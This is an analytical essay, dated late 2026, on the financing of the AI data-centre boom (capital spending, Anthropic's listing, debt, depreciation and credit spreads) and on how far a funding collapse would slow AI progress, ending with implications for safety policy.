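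Forecasts of 2027 spending vary, partly because they cover different companies. JM Financial's growth rate of 28% would bring spending by the same four companies to about $930 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* gives a Bank of America estimate of $1.16 trillion for the large cloud companies. S&P Global Ratings thinks the six largest could invest more than $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

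| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four companies | About $410 billion | $720–740 billion planned |
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.6 billion | $33.2 billion from January to September |
| Anthropic's operating loss | $8.1 billion | $0.7 billion from January to June |
| OpenAI's revenue run rate | $13 billion in August | $50 billion in late November |

Anthropic's figures come from its listing documents, as reported by Financial Express in *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and by Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. OpenAI is still private, so its run rates come from outside estimates and press reports, which are weaker evidence. A run rate also isn't money already earned.

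At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year. Adding OpenAI's run rate brings the total to $118 billion, about a sixth of what the four companies are spending in 2026. This comparison makes the spending look harder to cover than it is in one respect, since data centres last for years and the four also sell AI services to many other customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have to pay staff and other costs, so only part of their revenue can go towards data centres.

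### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge on loans that investors could exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $1 billion on such terms and the shares then triple in value, the company owes something worth $3 billion. It records a loss of $2 billion, although it has paid no cash.

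The operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. Anthropic prefers to cite an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, but this leaves out the shares it gives its employees, which are a cost to the other shareholders.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion, after more than doubling in the second quarter. The adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 11%, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' models, and he expects growth to pick up again.

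Anthropic has plenty of money for now. It held $131.7 billion at the end of June. Its listing raised up to $93.5 billion, including extra shares for the banks that ran the sale, and it sold another $26 billion of shares privately. The total is about $250 billion. But Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to pay for computing capacity, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly or keeps finding new investors.

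Its revenue could also fall quickly. Most customers pay based on how much they use its models, so they can cut their spending without cancelling a contract. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

OpenAI is probably further from breaking even than Anthropic. Niles put the two companies' combined third-quarter losses at about $8.4 billion. Since Anthropic made an adjusted profit that quarter, most of the loss was presumably OpenAI's, unless Niles counts costs that Anthropic's adjusted figure leaves out.

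### From cash to debt

For years the largest technology companies could pay for whatever they built out of their own income. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, shows how much this has changed. The third-quarter 2026 figures below come from Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays a Financial Times report. The middle column is the sum of the other two.

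| Company | Free cash flow | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | About $42 billion | $75.8 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | About $41 billion | Just over $50 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | About $33 billion | $35 billion |
| Microsoft | $18.6 billion | About $64 billion | $45.2 billion |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion to spare. Meta had never reported negative free cash flow since it went public in 2012. Even so, the four companies' operations brought in about $180 billion in three months, enough to pay for most of this construction without outside funding. If they built about an eighth less, they could pay for all the remaining construction themselves.

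The large cloud companies have chosen to borrow. Reuters reported on 2 December, in an analysis carried by CNA, that they had issued $279 billion of bonds in 2026, more than two and a half times their 2025 total. All AI-related borrowing came to more than $500 billion. Meta also wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). At the start of December, Amazon was seeking $13 billion from notes that lenders can convert into shares.

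Oracle has less room for error than the other large cloud companies, because its debts are far larger than the cash it generates.

Matt Brill, a bond portfolio manager at the investment firm Invesco, thinks the borrowing is less alarming than it looks. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) calculates that the large cloud companies' debts have grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) has grown by $323 billion. A household that borrowed an extra $36,500 after its yearly pay rose by $32,300 would not usually be in trouble.

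However, EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete. The household comparison works less well if the household must replace what the loan bought every few years. Brill's article discloses that his firm may hold these companies' bonds.

Brill expects free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 is similar, at −$163 billion. But the recovery Brill forecasts depends partly on capital expenditure growing more slowly. If he is right, the companies would avoid a debt crisis by ending the rapid growth in spending that has supported AI progress so far. Better methods or cheaper chips would then have to compensate for the slower growth in spending.

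### Leases, guarantees and suppliers who fund their customers

Some of the borrowing doesn't appear among the technology companies' own debts. A separate company, often called a special-purpose vehicle, borrows money, buys chips or a data centre, and leases them to the technology company. The lenders' claim is on that separate company, but the technology company has still promised to pay rent for years. Until the lease starts, that promise usually appears only in the notes to the technology company's accounts. SpaceX, for example, has a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers from the investment firm Apollo.

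Lenders may want a financially stronger company to guarantee a tenant's rent. The chipmaker Broadcom has promised to do this for Anthropic's leases of Broadcom equipment. Anthropic both buys and rents from Broadcom. According to CNA, Anthropic warned in its listing documents that this could lead to conflicts of interest it can't fully foresee or prevent.

The best-known case of a supplier funding its customer is the plan that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed data centres with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. OpenAI could then use that money to help pay for Nvidia's equipment.

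Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and a $7 billion profit. Its cash has fallen by $3 billion, and it holds a $10 billion stake in the customer. If the customer succeeds, the chipmaker has gained a valuable stake for $3 billion. If the customer fails, the chipmaker loses only $3 billion, but its sales will have made demand look $10 billion higher than outside money could support.

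Such deals can be sensible. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and Nvidia has more cash than most of its customers. The risk is that the supplier loses its investment and its sales at once, as some equipment makers did in the telecoms crash.

Nvidia later scaled back the planned investment, but its guarantee of OpenAI's leases exposes it to the same risk. Nvidia has also agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, according to Investing News Network.

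Suppliers also helped fund Anthropic. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were among the buyers in its $26 billion private share sale, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. But the public sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record. Most of the money therefore came from investors who don't sell Anthropic anything.

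### How long the chips last

Technology companies can report record profits and negative cash flow at the same time because of how accountants treat equipment. If a company buys a machine for $50 million and expects to use it for five years, it subtracts $10 million from its profit in each of those years, a charge called depreciation. Amazon's $75.8 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter reduced its cash immediately, but if all of it went on equipment with a five-year life, it would reduce profit by only $3.8 billion each quarter.

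The length of that life makes a large difference. The first column of figures below assumes that the four companies spend $725 billion in 2026, close to the middle of their forecasts, and divides this sum by three possible lifetimes. The other columns add the $410 billion from 2025 and the $930 billion that JM Financial's growth rate implies for 2027.

| Useful life | Yearly cost of 2026 spending | With 2025 | With 2025 and 2027 |
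|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $242 billion | $378 billion | $688 billion |
| Five years | $145 billion | $227 billion | $413 billion |
| Six years | $121 billion | $189 billion | $344 billion |

Even if the assets last six years, 2026 spending alone costs about as much per year as OpenAI and Anthropic currently earn in combined revenue. The annual cost grows as each new year adds more spending.

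These figures are too high because they treat everything as short-lived, while buildings and power connections can last 15 to 20 years. If 60% of the $725 billion goes to chips and other equipment and 40% to buildings and power connections that last 20 years, the yearly cost is about $102 billion with a five-year equipment life and $160 billion with a three-year life.

Companies choose these lifetimes, though auditors have to accept them. In January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI was making equipment obsolete sooner. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years the same month. That November, the investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits by using lifetimes that were too long. He estimated that they would understate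 depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

The companies argue that a chip no longer good enough to train the best models can still run older or smaller ones for customers. That is true as long as computing power is scarce. In a glut, customers can choose newer chips that do more work for the same electricity, and owners may have to switch off the old ones. A crash would therefore shorten the chips' useful lives just when their owners most needed the income. Since data centres are full today, the current demand for old chips doesn't show how long they would stay useful in a glut.

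Amazon's cloud business, AWS, illustrates how close the sums are. Its revenue grew by 39% in the year to the third quarter, to $46 billion, which is about $52 billion more at a yearly rate. Amazon plans $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. With a five-year life this adds $44 billion a year in depreciation, leaving $8 billion of the new revenue for electricity, staff and interest. With a three-year life it adds $73 billion, and the expansion loses money. (Some of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses, and much of the new capacity won't earn its full income until 2027, so the real position is better than this.)

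### Who is buying, and what they get

Demand is strong at the moment. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48% in the third quarter, even faster than AWS. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. About 250 had brought in at least $10 million each, more than companies usually spend on a trial.

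But adding Anthropic's growth to that of the cloud companies counts some of this demand twice. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its revenue, and much of that money went to the cloud companies.

There is much less evidence about what customers gain. The Bank of England study that Marcus cites found limited productivity improvements so far. American productivity grew faster than economists had expected over the summer of 2026, but one good quarter could have many causes. Google has found it harder than it hoped to sell advertising next to AI answers. Its managers admitted in October that AI answers and its chatbot, Gemini, still earned less from advertising than ordinary search links.

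Customers clearly want AI at today's prices, but it is unclear whether they would pay enough to cover the full cost of the data centres. S&P names uncertain adoption and falling prices per token as risks to AI-related credit. Companies that save less than they spend on AI will eventually notice, and usage-based pricing makes it easy for them to cut back.

### The market fall of autumn 2026

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October. In mid-October, a chart of the rising yields on CoreWeave's bonds spread on social media. CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell sharply, and AI shares fell around the world. The four largest cloud companies lost $900 billion of market value in late October, when they reported both strong demand and negative cash flow.

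| Date | Event | Nasdaq close | Below October record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | AI shares fall two days after the US midterm elections | 24,315 | 12% |
| 20 November | The Nasdaq's worst week since March 2020 ends | 22,618 | 18% |
| 23 November | Nvidia brings back its chief executive | 24,090 | 13% |
| 2 December | Investors move money from technology to other shares | 24,689 | 11% |

On 5 November, just after voters backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 fell by 4.4%, its biggest one-day fall since April 2025. Investors sold shares in the companies most closely tied to data-centre construction. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia fell by 17.3% and 9.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell by only 2–4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

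Spending on AI data centres can continue only if revenue grows to cover it or investors and lenders keep funding the gap. Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, published in June 2024, estimated that the industry would need about $600 billion in annual revenue to justify its spending on infrastructure. Some of the construction is now funded by debt. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital announced a joint venture to develop the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, at a cost of about $27 billion, partly financed by borrowing.

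Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had hoped for $70–78 a share and sold them at $83. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed the first day at just over $97, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows. The next day they fell by 8.5% and Nvidia fell by 14%. Most other shares fell too. The Dow Jones index, which contains fewer technology companies than the Nasdaq, lost 8% over the week (La Nación, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026*, 2026), nearly as much as the Nasdaq's 10%.

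On 23 November Nvidia's board brought Huang back. Nvidia's shares rose by 31% and the Nasdaq by 6.5%, although both lost some of these gains the next morning, as IBTimes Australia's *Nasdaq Drops 1.8% as Nvidia Tumbles 5% and Chip Stocks Retreat* reports. The market dipped again on 25 November, then recovered through the end of the month. By 2 December the Nasdaq was 6.2% higher than at the start of the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026).

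Several causes overlap and can be only partly separated. Worries about returns and borrowing came first, since CoreWeave's bonds and the cloud companies' shares fell before the elections and the scandal at Nvidia. Interest rates can't explain what happened on 5 November, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell that day from 4.90% to 4.84%. Economic news was also fairly good. That leaves fears specific to AI, including the limits on data centres, as the most likely cause.

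Nvidia's leadership accounts for a good part of the fall in its own share price, but probably not most of it. The shares lost 47.5% of their value between 6 October and 20 November, so a holding worth $100 fell to $52.50. When Huang returned, the shares rose 31% in a day, which took the holding back to about $69 and recovered roughly a third of the loss.

Higher interest rates made matters worse, and they hurt AI companies more than most because so much of those companies' expected profit is far in the future. Someone who could earn 5% on a safe bond would pay about $61 today for a profit of $100 in ten years. At 6% they would pay about $56, or 9% less, while the value of a $100 profit due next year would fall by only 1%. By 2 December the ten-year yield had reached 5.08%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end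 mixed as rotation continues* (2026). But the Nasdaq was slightly higher that day than on 5 November, when the yield was about a quarter of a point lower, so rates don't explain the timing of the fall.

### Are lenders choosing or leaving?

Bond prices are a better guide than share prices to whether construction can continue, because they determine the cost of new borrowing. A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays above the rate on a safe government bond. Analysts measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Reuters calculated how far spreads had risen in three months on 110 AI-related bonds that mature between 2029 and 2033.

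| Borrower | Median rise in spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Major cloud companies, including Oracle | 18 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| CoreWeave | 557 |

On a new $10 billion loan, a rise of 118 basis points adds $118 million a year in interest, and a rise of 18 basis points adds $18 million. CoreWeave's ordinary bonds now yield around 17.5%, so it would pay $1.75 billion a year in interest to borrow $10 billion at that rate. The company has said it plans to avoid such borrowing through 2027.

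Lenders may be sorting strong borrowers from weak ones. For example, Black Pearl Compute and Galaxy both borrowed to build data centres, but the spread on Black Pearl's debt, with Amazon as its tenant, rose by 61 basis points, while the spread for Galaxy, whose tenant is CoreWeave, rose by 290. Lenders also looked at the projects themselves. S&P downgraded Edged Compute's bonds after delays in getting electricity pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028.

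CoreWeave can still borrow if it offers security. It expected to pay 7–7.5% on a loan secured on Nvidia chips, which would cover more than 90% of the project's cost. This doesn't help the holders of its ordinary bonds, because the more chips and contracts CoreWeave pledges to new lenders, the less is left for everyone else if it fails. Brill adds that average spreads for financially sound American companies are still low, in the high 70s of basis points. S&P expects lenders to become choosier in 2027 but to keep lending.

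The other reading is that a wider withdrawal has begun and the weakest borrowers have felt it first. JM Financial's analysts take OpenAI's smaller November funding round as the first sign. OpenAI has also ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave safety as the reason and said there was no financial pressure to list. Banks also paused a large loan for a Malaysian data centre, but only after the US began requiring licences to ship advanced chips there, so the pause is weak evidence that they are losing faith in AI.

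The stronger argument for this reading is that the weak borrowers build capacity for the strong ones. If neoclouds can't borrow, companies like Meta and OpenAI have to pay for more of the construction themselves, when Meta is already short of cash and OpenAI is losing money. Borrowing is also growing. Goldman Sachs expects the big technology companies to add $400 billion of debt in 2027, while S&P expects total bond sales worldwide to grow by only 2.7%. Lenders who were happy to hold some AI debt may not want that much more.

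The evidence up to early December fits the first reading better. The four largest companies pay barely more to borrow than they did three months earlier, and Anthropic completed a record listing in the worst week for technology shares since 2020. But lenders can slow the industry without abandoning it. If only the strongest companies can borrow cheaply, the industry builds less and depends on fewer sources of money.

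The following figures should help to tell the two readings apart. The thresholds in the last column are rough judgements.

| Figure | Latest | Would suggest a wider withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Up 15 basis points in three months | A rise of 100 or more |
| CoreWeave's secured borrowing | 7–7.5% expected | No lenders, or a rate near that of its ordinary bonds |
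| Capital expenditure plans for 2027 | Forecasts of $930 billion for four companies to over $1.4 trillion for six | Cuts for lack of money, not because of late deliveries |
| Anthropic's revenue | Up 47% in the third quarter | Little growth for two quarters |
| OpenAI's run rate | Flat for two months | Flat or falling by mid-2027 |

Revenue is the most important of these over a year or more, because lenders can tolerate negative cash flow for a long time if sales are growing. Spreads would give an earlier warning. The rental price of older chips would also be very informative. If customers still pay well to rent five-year-old chips after supply has caught up with demand, the cloud companies' accounts are roughly right and their debts are manageable. If rental prices collapse, the companies will have to write off equipment they are still paying for.

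## How much a fall in funding would slow AI progress

If lenders and shareholders did withdraw, AI models would probably keep improving, because higher spending is only one of three reasons they get better. Chips also do more work per dollar each year, and researchers find better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that over the past decade investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year, the amount of compute a dollar buys grew about 1.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year.

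Multiplying the three gives the growth in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips. The product is about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten.

### If spending stopped growing

Here is an illustrative example. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Then budgets freeze, and compute grows only because each dollar buys 1.35 times as much as the year before. Effective compute now grows 1.35 × 3, or about fourfold a year. Test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the fair comparison is

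ln 4.05 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.52.

Progress would continue at about half its old pace, or about seven points a year instead of 14 on Epoch's capabilities index. That is close to the pace before April 2024, which nobody called an AI winter.

The hardware figure is slightly pessimistic. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But the growth has been uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over, so a funding freeze between chip generations would slow progress more at first.

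A freeze would also take years to have its full effect on developers that own their chips. If a developer's purchases had grown fivefold each year and its chips work for five years, its total compute would still double in the first year of flat spending. Growth would not slow to 1.35-fold a year until the fifth year.

Developers could also put more of their existing compute into each new model. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, and that longer training runs contributed a factor of about 1.5 to that growth. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The company could raise that share for a while, but would have to run fewer experiments.

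### If better algorithms need more compute

The example assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless of budgets. That may be too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also reports that much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only in very large models. Limits on compute would therefore make new methods harder to discover and to use.

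A developer might hire more researchers to make up for having fewer chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models to estimate how well this would work. Researchers and compute replace each other easily in the first model but hardly at all in the second, which allows for experiments getting bigger as leading AI models do. The data are too limited to show which estimate is right.

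The table extends the example. "Half as fast" means that algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold.

| Spending | Algorithms | Yearly growth of effective compute | Pace compared with the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | Improve threefold a year | 15-fold | 100% |
| Frozen | Improve threefold a year | 4.1-fold | 52% |
| Frozen | Improve half as fast | 2.3-fold | 31% |
| Frozen | Slow down as much as compute does | 1.7-fold | 19% |
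| Halves every year | Improve threefold a year | 2.0-fold | 26% |
| Halves every year | Improve half as fast | 1.2-fold | 6% |

The size of the slowdown depends about as much on how heavily algorithmic progress relies on compute as on whether spending freezes or keeps falling. If spending halves once and then stays flat, while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the cut itself sets progress back by about six months at the new, slower pace. A 90% cut sets it back by about 20 months. These figures leave out the effect of researchers losing their jobs.

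CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in an older report that better hardware and algorithms probably wouldn't fully make up for slower growth in compute. It expected researchers to focus more on particular applications, citing AlphaFold, which made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology without record amounts of compute.

### Forecasts of a compute slowdown

The most detailed forecast takes the gloomier view of algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two equations:

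time horizon = F(A × C)

A′ ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, A′ is its rate of change, C is training compute and E is compute for experiments. F is an unknown function, β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ describes how much extra compute speeds up the search. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

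Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending plans, as the press reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. AI models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the work towards them happens after compute growth slows.

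As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share training methods. Time horizons rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, but flattened a little at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays are much longer, growing from two years to seven for week-long tasks. Including human researchers in their model makes little difference, because halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%.

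The forecast's dates already look too late. The forecast assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months, but recent estimates are closer to four, and METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month, about 167 hours, is nearly four doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, models would reach that horizon in mid-2027, before the slowdown in the forecast begins. The later funding falls, the fewer milestones are left for the fall to delay. The proportional rule may still hold despite the errors in the dates.

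Growth in compute could also slow while investors are still willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argues that investors will expand in steps and wait to see the returns from each. Larger steps take longer, because a company can buy chips in about six months, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to 2035.

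There was no sign of this slowdown a year later. Epoch had assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but by late 2026 OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold a year. Epoch also noted at the time that xAI had built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual two years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts the mildest slowdown. If developers scale up as far as practical limits allow over the next decade, effective training compute grows about fivefold a year, compared with at least tenfold so far. That is about 70% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. This forecast assumes that developers can still pay for all of that scaling, so it shows the effect of practical limits rather than of a fall in funding.

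### AI research on existing chips

AI systems that do AI research might keep progress going without new chips. The main argument for this is in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought. Eth and Davidson imagine that AI can do all the work of AI researchers while the amount of hardware stays fixed.

If these AI researchers find algorithms that are twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But new ideas get harder to find, so each doubling in efficiency takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up if it takes less than twice as much, and slows down if it takes more. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, and that this probably outpaces the growth in research effort. So they think progress could accelerate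 even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

They discuss two obstacles. Fixed hardware limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new model can take months. They answer that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs faster. This is plausible, but it raises the same disagreement about compute and researchers that the two models above don't resolve. Their scenario also needs full automation, which a funding collapse might delay.

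Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is strong enough yet. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress speeds up without any growth in staff or compute. In outline, it requires

r × p × 6.5 > 1.

- **r** is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. They use 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
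- **p** is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index.
- **6.5** is the number of index points that a developer gains by multiplying effective compute by about 2.7.

So p has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate p, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. According to a survey of Anthropic's staff, the speed-up that engineers got from AI rose from about nothing to fourfold over roughly the same period. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is below 15%, so on this estimate algorithmic progress would slow if staff and compute stopped growing.

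The 9% average is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their speed-up, and faster engineering isn't the same as faster research. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

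AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. On a fixed budget, chips used to run AI researchers are not available for experiments. For now, AI's help with AI research would probably soften the effect of a funding freeze but not cancel it.

### Who would go on paying

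The largest cloud companies could hold their spending roughly at the level planned for 2026 without borrowing, but it would have to stop growing. At their third-quarter pace, the operations of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would bring in $720 billion of cash a year, about what the four planned to invest in 2026.

Cloud companies might be unable or unwilling to keep funding AI in a crash. Some of their cash comes from AI companies that pay their bills with investors' money, so it would shrink. Their shareholders might also want them to pay dividends instead of building data centres. However, Croucher (2026) argues in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that AI can thrive even if many of the companies financing it falter.

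Independent AI companies differ more in how much they depend on new investors. Anthropic's revenue is well above what it spends on compute, so it could probably keep its compute flat without new investment, but it couldn't keep quadrupling it every year for long. OpenAI is still losing money, so it would have to raise prices or make cuts even to keep its compute flat.

Neoclouds would probably be the first to have to stop expanding. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave, a neocloud, pays about 7% interest on 96% of its debt, because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. It pays far more interest on the ordinary bonds that fund its next data centres. Its existing data centres could therefore keep running while the new ones went unbuilt. Credit had already tightened before the November sell-off. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: The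 $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that global AI borrowing fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September.

Governments could hardly replace all of this money. NDTV Profit's *The AI Boom Is Bigger Than Dotcom Bubble* reports an estimate that AI investment will average 3.6% of US GDP from 2025 to 2032, a share similar to American military spending. Supporting one leading developer would be much cheaper. Anthropic's compute costs about $40 billion a year, or a little over 0.1% of US GDP. A government that feared falling behind a rival might pay that much. The United States and Britain spent smaller sums for the same reason after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project.

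China's AI industry depends less on American investors, but it would start from a smaller base. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. If Colossus 2 stopped growing and Horinger grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI computing capacity, Horinger would take nearly three years to catch up. A long funding freeze in the United States could therefore narrow the gap, if China kept spending and could get enough chips.

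### Slowing down by choice or by law

A developer that runs out of money may also lose its chips and staff, whereas one that pauses for safety reasons keeps all three and can start again when it chooses. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the start of December that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because of competition with China, but that developers should slow down enough to proceed safely.

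Limits on data centres reduce compute directly but leave developers with money for salaries or for building elsewhere, so in terms of the table, compute slows while algorithms may keep improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about an eighth of what the four largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

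Legal limits can deprive the industry of funding as well as building sites, because investors who expect them may withdraw before any law passes. NDTV Profit links the early November sell-off, for example, to the new Democratic majorities in Congress.

### What a winter would mean for AI safety and policy

A slowdown would give safety researchers more time. Progress that took four years at the boom's pace would take eight years at half that pace and 20 years at a fifth of it. Researchers could study models that didn't go out of date within months, and governments could write rules for systems they had already seen in use.

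But there might be fewer people working on AI safety to use that time. Many AI safety donors' wealth rises and falls with AI shares, so their grants could shrink in a crash. Developers short of money could cut safety teams along with other spending.

Leicht also worries that policymakers might relax if there were few striking advances, while companies pressed them to drop safety rules to revive growth. He fears a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect, in which people who had warned of rapidly growing risks would seem to have been wrong, and officials would distrust their next warning. This would be unfair to anyone whose warning depended on progress continuing, since a funding collapse doesn't show that more capable systems would have been safe. People who had predicted dangerous AI by a particular year would find it harder to defend themselves.

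Some risks would keep growing even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Abilities that only a few companies now have, such as finding large numbers of security flaws in software, would spread to almost anyone who wanted them. The estimate assumes research on chips and algorithms continues, so a deep winter would slow this spread too.

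Leicht illustrates the explosive recovery he expects by imagining that compute has become 100 times cheaper. At the improvement rates above, that would take about 12 to 15 years. Any developers still working would also use the cheaper chips as they arrived, so less potential would be left unused when investors returned. If spending fell by 90% and later returned to its old level, compute would jump tenfold, equivalent to about 17 months of growth at the boom's rate of fivefold a year. That would be fast but not unprecedented. If chip factories had closed during the downturn, Epoch's lead times would apply to the recovery as well.

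His point about adoption is harder to answer. Early chatbots had many faults, but they did little harm because few people depended on them. After a plateau, companies would already have AI built into their systems and the public would be used to it, so a much more capable model could spread quickly. Its faults would then affect many people before developers found them.

Leicht recommends saying openly that AI progress could plateau, rather than confidently predicting that it will be steady. One objection is that hedged warnings attract less attention, which would be a problem if the boom continues and the danger is near. He also wants governments to hire experts and give them the access and tools to follow the field. A government short of money might cut this staff during a lull, when they seemed to have little to do. But experts can adapt if the next generation of AI works differently from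 language models, while detailed rules written for today's systems might not apply to it.
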